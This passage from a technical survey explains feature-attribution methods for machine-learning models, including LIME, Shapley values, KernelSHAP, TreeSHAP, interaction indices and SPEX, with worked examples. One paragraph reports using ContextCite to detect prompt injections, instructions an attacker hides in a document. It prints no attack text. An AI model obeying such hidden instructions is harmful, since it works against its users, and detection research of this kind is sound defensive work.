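$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(h(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, h(z))^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise. Solving the optimization problem exactly with this penalty is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares. The function $\pi$ is called the kernel, and its width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance $D$ grows.

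In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers that used at most ten words from any one review. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test was fairly easy for LIME because one of the two kinds of classifier was itself a weighted sum of words passed through a fixed curve.

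They also deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the photographs a second time may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

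LIME can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label. They also warn that a model may be so non-linear, even near the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful. They suggest showing users the surrogate's error on the sampled copies, which gives some indication of this problem.

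### Kernel width

For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), with "off" meaning 0, there are only four masks, so LIME can use all of them. The output is 0 when both features are off and 1 otherwise. If all four masks count equally, the best linear fit is $0.25 + 0.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2$, and each feature gets 0.5. If the all-off mask has almost no weight, the best fit is close to the constant 1, because the other three masks all have an output of 1, and each feature gets close to 0.

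Between these extremes, the coefficients change smoothly with $\sigma$. If $D^2$ is the number of features that are off, each coefficient is $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight with one feature off | Weight with both off | Coefficient of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |

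The model, the input and the meaning of "off" are the same in every row, so only the kernel width has changed the explanation. The table also shows that LIME does not satisfy completeness. At $\sigma = 1$, the two coefficients add up to 0.54, but the output differs by 1 between the all-on and all-off inputs.

With a very narrow kernel, the fit depends almost entirely on masks with at most one part off, so LIME's coefficients approach the occlusion attributions. For a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive the limit

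$$w_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big),$$

where the averages run over masks that keep each part with probability one half. This is the average effect of switching on part $j$ when about half of the other parts are missing. In the example it is $2 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.5$. Both are legitimate quantities, but they answer different questions, and a bar chart of LIME coefficients doesn't show which one the user has got. Yet another choice of weights makes the same linear fit return Shapley values.

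### LIME on tables

For tabular data, the standard software divides each feature's range into quartiles, and a mask records whether a sampled value falls in the same quartile as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a version of this for linear models. It proves that the coefficients converge with enough samples, and that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But a feature the model uses can also get zero. With ten features and the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two weights are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

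Their formula amounts to multiplying the model's weight for a feature by the feature's average over samples inside the quartile minus its average over samples outside it, with closer samples counting more. For the pump from the first section, today's bearing temperature of 62 °C lies in the quartile from 60 to 62.7. With a very wide kernel, the formula gives temperature a coefficient of 8.7 micrometres, close to the attribution of 10 relative to the mean. At a kernel width of about 2.8 degrees, the samples above and below the quartile balance out, and the coefficient is 0. At 2 degrees it is −2.3, as if warmth reduced the predicted wear. More samples would not help, because the coefficients converge to these values.

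This failure depends on measuring distance between feature values, as Garreau and von Luxburg do. The standard software measures distance between masks. Garreau and von Luxburg expected both distances to behave alike, but they differ for a linear model with independently sampled features. The average output of such a model is exactly linear in the mask, so the standard software produces the same fit whatever the weights, and temperature gets 8.7 at any kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui prove the corresponding result for images. With the standard software, kernel width therefore matters only for non-linear models, which are the models people need LIME for.

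### Variation between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this and other sources of uncertainty. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run. With a kernel width of 0.25 and over 2,000 masks, the average overlap (the number of shared superpixels divided by the number in either list) was about 0.4, which corresponds to about 11 shared superpixels out of 20.

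They trace the problem to tiny weights. By their formula, for an image with 20 superpixels, the weight is about $10^{-70}$ for a mask with half of them off and only $10^{-7}$ even for a mask with one off. About one random mask in 50,000 has at most one superpixel off. The software also adds a ridge penalty, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero. When the weights are this small, the penalty dominates, and chance largely determines which superpixels rank highest.

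It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary use. Tan and colleagues call 0.25 the default width and measure distance by the number of superpixels that are off. Garreau and Mardaoui also give 0.25 as the default, but they use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and never exceeds 1 here. By their formula, a typical sample, with half its superpixels off, still has a weight of about 0.5. That should make the runs vary less, but it also means the explanation is hardly local.

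Tan and colleagues address this by sampling close to the input. Each superpixel stays on with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and every sample has equal weight. This converges to the same answer as LIME, and they report stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But stable explanations can still be uninformative. At a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula switches off a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. Almost all of a few hundred samples would then be copies of the original photograph, and the explanations would agree because they contained no information.

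Another of their variants adds Gaussian noise to the input, so the user doesn't need to choose a value to represent an absent feature. This variant is closely related to SmoothGrad and has the same problem with saturation. Ten people rated this family of methods 3.37 out of 5 for matching their intuitions, compared with 2.96 for LIME, but these ratings only measure plausibility.

Earlier remedies also have drawbacks, according to Tan and colleagues. One replaces random samples with similar cases from the training data. The resulting explanation is repeatable but may describe the model poorly near the input. Another keeps sampling until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable, which takes much more computation. LIME now has so many variants that a 2025 survey is titled *Which LIME should I trust?* Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the choices behind an attribution,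 which for LIME include how it samples its neighbourhood.

### Where the segments fall

Image explanations also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. When $p = 2$, each gets about one half, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape. When $p = 5$, each gets only about 0.06, so a finer segmentation can make an important object look unimportant. DSEG-LIME, a variant cited in the 2025 survey, tries to improve the segmentation.

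The replacement colour can also hide a superpixel's importance. By default, the LIME software fills a switched-off superpixel with its own average colour. If the superpixel was already a uniform colour, the image doesn't change, so the coefficient is near zero however much the model depends on that superpixel.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, LIME often picks the same superpixels as integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. They compared the top five from each method, using the same overlap measure as Tan and colleagues. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much deeper InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05. This agreement doesn't show that either method is right. Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient computations, while LIME needed 1,000 model runs.

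### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

A language model often answers from documents supplied along with the question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME's approach to find which sentences in those documents led to a given statement. They delete each sentence with probability one half and compute the probability $p$ that the model would still produce the same statement. They then fit a linear surrogate to its logit:

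$$\log \frac{p(z)}{1 - p(z)} \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

A linear function is better suited to predicting the logit than a probability, because the logit can take any value and a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. ContextCite has no kernel, so its coefficients, like those of LIME with a wide kernel, describe a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing. If two sentences contain the same fact, occlusion may give both a score close to zero, while ContextCite can credit both.

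In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can come close if most of the coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two when removed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of surrogate to individual tokens, again with fewer deletions than tokens.

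Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat the alternatives they tried, which included attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. They measured how well the coefficients predict the effect of new random deletions, the kind of change the surrogate was fitted to. Predicting the effect of small changes to a complete context is harder. They also measured how much the log-probability of the statement fell after deleting the top-ranked sentences, which is closer to that harder test.

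A sentence with a large coefficient influenced the statement but may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should rank high even though it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the ranking to look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95 percent of the time. Some sentence also ranks first in a harmless document, so a person still has to read the top-ranked sentences to tell an attack from an ordinary source.

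## Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) depended on the kernel width, and the method provides no basis for choosing one. Shapley values have no such setting. They are justified by a theorem that only one way of dividing the credit among the features has all of a short list of desirable properties. In this example, that division gives each feature 0.5.

The formula needs a value function $v(S)$, which returns the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. In this section, the features in $S$ keep their values from the input $x$, and the others take their values from the baseline $x'$. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, then $v(N) = f(x)$ and $v(\varnothing) = f(x')$. Interventional and conditional value functions, which the next section covers, use data instead to fill in the features outside $S$.

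### Two forms of the formula

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in output when $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these contributions over all sets that don't contain $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Equivalently, it is the average over all $d!$ orderings, as the first section described. If $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of features ahead of $i$ in the ordering $\pi$, then

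$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\big].$$

The two forms agree because the members of $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining features can follow $i$ in $(d - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Their product is the number of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The sets of each size have a total weight of $1/d$, so the contribution of feature $i$ to an empty input counts as much as its contribution to the input that lacks only that feature. Occlusion uses only the second contribution.

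### The properties that single it out

Completeness holds because, in any one ordering, adding the features one at a time moves the output from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$, so the contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Shapley values average these contributions over all orderings, so they have the same sum. In a loan model, the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

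Symmetry requires two features to receive equal attributions if they add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. The order of the columns in a table, for instance, can't affect the result.

A feature that adds nothing to $v$ for any set gets a Shapley value of zero, as humidity did in the pump example. However, under a conditional value function, a feature that the model ignores can still change $v$ and receive credit.

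Additivity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. This property suits a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, but it makes the attributions depend on the scale of the output. Suppose one feature adds 4 to the log-odds of a prediction and another adds 1, starting from log-odds of 0. Their attributions are in the ratio 4 to 1 on the log-odds scale, but about 3 to 1 on the probability scale.

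Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee build on Young's 1985 variant of this result, whose main requirement they call consistency. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same. They conclude that any additive attribution method that doesn't return Shapley values violates completeness or consistency.

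Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate consistency. The earlier example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), has the same output as $x_1 x_2 / 3$ on all four subsets of features. Consistency therefore requires the same attributions for both functions. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the minimum and (0.5, 0.5) for the product, because it also depends on the outputs between the baseline and the input. Users who care about those intermediate outputs may not consider this a fault.

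The theorem also does not determine which value function to use, so two people can both compute Shapley values correctly for the same prediction and get different numbers.

### An interaction split in two

The model $f(x) = 2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$ outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 6 at (1, 1, 1). The product contributes only when both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are present, so whichever of them is added later gets all 4 units.

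| Ordering | Added by $x_1$ | Added by $x_2$ | Added by $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attribution (2, 2, 2) is also correct for $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, a model without interactions. A reader who sees three equal bars can't tell the two models apart, although setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 2 in the model without the product and by 4 in the model with it.

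An interaction between features can make the sign of an attribution misleading. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 1, as its attribution. Both symptoms appear to raise the score, yet removing either one would raise it from 2 to 5.

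Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for this score, and 52 people to divide a prize that depended on the best score among three men. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. This is evidence that people find Shapley values plausible, but an equal split can seem fair and still hide what the model does.

### Sampling orderings

An arbitrary model can behave differently on every subset of features, so computing exact Shapley values from its outputs alone takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features. That is about a million for 20 features, a billion for 30, and $10^{90}$ for a 300-word film review with one feature per word.

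Permutation sampling draws random orderings and averages each feature's contribution over them. One ordering takes $d + 1$ evaluations and yields one contribution for every feature. In the example above, $x_2$ adds either 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 2. After 100 random orderings, the standard error of its attribution is 0.2, and halving that takes 400 orderings. For $x_1$, which doesn't interact with other features, a single ordering gives the exact attribution.

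The completeness check that works for integrated gradients can't detect this error. The attributions from each ordering sum to exactly 6, and so do their averages over any number of orderings. Sampling too few orderings shifts credit between $x_2$ and $x_3$ without changing the total, so users have to repeat the run or compute standard errors to judge how accurate the attributions are.

Following each random ordering with its reverse removes the sampling error here. If $x_2$ comes before $x_3$ in one, it comes after $x_3$ in the other, so a single pair of orderings gives the exact Shapley values, (2, 2, 2). The same is true for any model whose interactions involve at most two features.

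Language models add another source of error because they usually sample their words at random, so the same subset of the prompt can produce different outputs. If the software recomputes $v(S)$ each time it appears in the formula, the intermediate terms no longer cancel and completeness can fail. *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends storing the first output for each subset and reusing it, which restores the Shapley properties and saves computation. Averaging several outputs per subset makes the attributions more stable but doesn't restore completeness if the software draws new outputs each time. Each stored output is a single random draw, so another run may give different attributions.

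### KernelSHAP

SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty on the number of coefficients and gives each subset the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

KernelSHAP then chooses the $\phi_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2.$$

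The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\varnothing)$ and the attributions must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The sum then covers only the other subsets.

With three features, all six intermediate subsets have the same weight. For $2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, the best fit is again (2, 2, 2). It predicts 2 for each feature alone and 4 for each pair, which is wrong by 2 on four of the six subsets. The fit to an additive model would have no error, so the size of the error is a sign of hidden interactions. A bar chart of the attributions doesn't show this error.

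KernelSHAP's weight, unlike LIME's, rises again when almost all features are switched off. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

Fitting all $2^d$ subsets takes at least as much computation as the original formula, so KernelSHAP fits a random sample of them. Each evaluation helps to estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three of its 100. KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer evaluations than sampling the contributions directly, especially when the regression was regularised.

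Later work has improved how the subsets are sampled. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) describes a method by Musco and Witter that draws the subset size uniformly. With a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $d \log d$, the method is guaranteed to fit the full set of subsets almost as well as the best possible linear surrogate. This does not guarantee accurate attributions, because the individual $\phi_i$ can still have sizeable errors if strong interactions make even the best linear fit poor.

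PolySHAP adds products of features to the regression, then divides each product's coefficient equally among its features to get Shapley values. For $2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, it finds the coefficients 2 and 4 and returns (2, 2, 2). Practitioners had long known that KernelSHAP improves when they sample each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this pairing gives exactly the same estimates as adding all products of two features, given enough samples to fit both regressions.

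The tests covered 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features. With paired samples, adding products of three features to the regression reduced the error further, but only modestly on tasks with 60 or more features. A task with 101 features has 166,650 possible triples, and the tests allowed at most 20,000 evaluations, so the regression could include only a few of the triples.

### TreeSHAP and other exact methods

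Exact computation is feasible when the model's structure allows a shortcut. Besides linear models, this is true of the maximum of $d$ numbers, for which Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose running time grows with $d^2$. The most widely used shortcut is TreeSHAP, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a depth of at most $D$, its running time is

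$$O(T L D^2).$$

By this formula, 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each take around 2.3 million basic steps, however many columns the table has.

Additivity lets TreeSHAP treat each tree separately. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features that the tree tests on the way there. TreeSHAP descends the tree and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would flow down each branch, which has the same effect as running all $2^d$ subsets at once. When the tree tests a feature that is not in the subset, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way. If the tree tests the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the earlier step before continuing.

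For deep networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for small components such as a maximum and combines them with DeepLIFT's backward pass. Deep SHAP is fast, but its values are approximate because the combination step treats the network as linear.

Other models may have no efficient algorithm for computing SHAP values. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) considers the simplest case, in which all features are statistically independent. Efficient algorithms exist in this case for several popular kinds of classifier, but not for some other common ones, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

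*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the type of model, the value function, the assumed data distribution, and whether the explanation is local or global. It extends results like TreeSHAP to richer data distributions and proves that the computation is intractable for neural networks and tree ensembles, even in simplified settings.

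That seems to contradict TreeSHAP, probably because the term "tree ensemble" covers different models. TreeSHAP relies on the output being a sum or average of the trees' outputs. If the trees vote and the model returns only the winning class, the output is not a sum, so additivity doesn't help.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives a number to a group of features as well as to each feature alone. For a pair, the basic quantity is what the two features add together beyond what each adds separately, given that the features in $T$ are already present:

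$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = v(T \cup \{i, j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

For $2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, this is 4 for the pair $x_2, x_3$ and 0 for the other pairs, whatever $T$ is. A positive value means the features reinforce each other, and a negative value means they are redundant or work against each other. The value is −1 for the pair in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and −8 for the pair fever and cough.

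*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of indices that average this quantity, or its equivalent for larger groups, over the sets $T$. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley weights to groups. The Banzhaf index gives every set $T$ equal weight, so it mostly reflects inputs with about half of the features missing.

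The indices disagree when the model contains an interaction among more features than the explanation includes. For example, the output of $x_1x_2x_3$ rises by 1 from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 1, 1). If the explanation covers only single features and pairs, the formulas give the following values.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
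| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor gives each single feature only the effect it has alone and divides the three-way interaction among the pairs. Faith-Shapley fits $v$ as closely as possible using single features and pairs, under KernelSHAP's weights, and this fit requires a coefficient of −1/6 for each single feature. Both methods satisfy completeness, but a reader could take the −1/6 to mean that each feature lowers the output, which none of them ever does.

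Listing every group also quickly becomes impractical, since 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five. Most methods for estimating interaction indices list all groups up to the chosen size, so researchers have mainly used them on inputs of around 20 features.

### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In its example, a language model classifies "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Single-word attributions give "never" and "fails" separate positive credit, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

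SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, writes the value function as a sum of parity terms, a form of the Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Each term flips its sign whenever a member of $T$ enters or leaves $S$. For $2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, the only non-zero coefficients are 2 for the empty set, −1 for each single feature and 1 for the pair $x_2, x_3$. The Shapley values follow directly:

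$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Sets with an even number of members don't appear in this formula, so the coefficient of the pair, which distinguishes this model from $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, doesn't affect the attributions. Pairing a subset with its complement helps KernelSHAP for the same reason. The even terms are identical for both subsets, so they cancel in the difference.

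To find the large coefficients without trying every set, SPEX proceeds in four steps:

1. Query the model on a structured family of 256 masks. The transform of these outputs has 256 bins, and each bin contains the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the queries with certain groups of features flipped from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient $F(T)$ changes sign if the flipped group contains an odd number of members of $T$.
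3. Work out $T$ from the pattern of sign changes. The groups follow an error-correcting code from digital communications, so a standard decoding algorithm can recover $T$ even if smaller coefficients in the same bin disturb some of the signs.
4. Subtract the coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and continue until no more can be decoded.

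Kang and colleagues use three such families and assume that most interactions involve at most five features. The number of flipped groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so their formula gives about 25,000 model runs for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000.

SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with DistilBERT and Llama-3.2-3B. Faithfulness was measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved faithfulness by up to about 20 percent over attributions to single features. For one question with a 128-sentence context, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

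This measure favours methods fitted to random masks, most of which hide about half of the input. Shapley values give more weight to nearly full and nearly empty inputs. For $2x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, the Shapley attributions predict the eight possible outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.5, while the best linear surrogate reaches 0.75. On the real datasets, SHAP's $R^2$ was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average output. That is a good reason not to use SHAP to predict the effect of random deletions, but it doesn't show that the attributions were wrong as Shapley values.

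Kang and colleagues also studied a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle.

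### ProxySPEX and later methods

Tens of thousands of model runs per explanation is a lot for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as few, meaning that if a group of features has a large coefficient, so do the smaller groups within it. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80 percent of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest.

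Part of this pattern comes from using parity terms. Even the single product $4x_2x_3$ has parity coefficients of equal size for $x_2$, for $x_3$ and for the pair, although neither feature has an effect on its own. The finding is still useful for computation because boosted decision trees learn functions with this structure well.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients match the faithfulness of the full set. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, and roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a lasso on single features. Running time fell less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They also found that the trees do poorly on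 simulated functions with few but non-hierarchical interactions.

Errors in the trees carry over to the explanation, because ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees and not those of the language model. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, can correct for this by using additivity again. If $\hat v$ is the trees' version of the value function, then

$$\phi(v) = \phi(\hat v) + \phi(v - \hat v).$$

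ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the same model runs. The exact step takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whereas extracting Fourier coefficients takes time that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with tree depth.

Thies and colleagues report lower errors for their method than for ProxySPEX or KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. Many of the models explained in their tabular tests are built from trees, which may favour a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for transformers and other models.

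The correction term is useful in fewer cases. For interactions of up to $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, its variance can grow as $d^{k-1}$ divided by the number of model runs. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, interactions of up to three features would require far more than a million runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, it made the computation about ten times slower without improving the explanation.

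Some tasks don't need interactions. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to find attention heads that matter for a task, by switching off heads instead of words. It chose which heads to keep better than a lasso did. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a method that ignores interactions to find the heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, this method performed about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage, since Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size.

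## What it means to remove a feature

The Shapley formula needs an output for every subset of features, but few models can run with some of their inputs missing. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all replace the missing features with other values, and integrated gradients does much the same by starting from a baseline. The credit a feature receives depends on these replacement values as well as on the model.

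### Four ways to fill the gap

Write $x_S$ for the values of the known features and $\bar S$ for the set of missing ones. The previous section used the simplest option, a fixed baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Zero is a popular baseline, but its meaning can be arbitrary. In the pump example, a baseline of 0 °C gave the bearing temperature an attribution of 310. If the thermometer used Fahrenheit, a baseline of zero would be a colder temperature, and the attribution for the same prediction would be 399. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a mean baseline removes this dependence on how a column is coded. However, for a person of average height and weight, both features then get an attribution of zero.

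An interventional value function draws the missing values from data, independently of the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

In practice, the software takes many rows of training data, overwrites the features in $S$ in each row with their values from $x$, runs the model on each row, and averages the outputs. The missing features keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlations with the known features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed with each row as a fixed baseline.

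For a linear model, averaging over a reference distribution gives the same attribution as using the mean of the data as a single baseline. For other models, the two attributions can differ even in sign. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is standard normal, the attribution at $x = 0.5$ is $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$ with the mean as the baseline. The average output over the data is 1, so the attribution with the reference distribution is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$.

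A conditional value function averages the output over inputs that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The last option is to retrain the model without the removed features. If $f_S$ is a model trained only on the features in $S$, then $v(S) = f_S(x_S)$. This needs no filler values, but it requires a model for each of the $2^d$ subsets, and the attributions describe what all those models learned rather than what $f$ does.

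### A feature the model ignores

Suppose the data have two standard normal features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0, so every method has a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

With an interventional value function, knowing $x_2$ doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. With a conditional one, $v(\{2\})$ is the average of $x_1$ among inputs with $x_2 = 1$, which is 0.8. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

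$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.4.$$

| How missing features are filled | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Retraining, if the outcome to predict is $x_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) |

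The conditional result doesn't contradict the Shapley theorem, because $x_2$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$.

Interventional and conditional values always agree when the features are independent, and sometimes when they aren't. For example, both are (1, 1) for $x_1 + x_2$ at the same input.

The conditional and interventional versions of SHAP are easy to confuse. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP approximates it by drawing missing features independently of the known ones, so its output is interventional. The original TreeSHAP computes neither version exactly. Its branch weights capture some correlations, but it assigns zero attribution to any feature that no tree uses.

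### The case for intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the quantity KernelSHAP computes as an approximation is the right one. They rely on the distinction in causal inference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that $x_2$ is high should expect $x_1$ to be high too, but typing a high value for $x_2$ into the model leaves $x_1$ unchanged.

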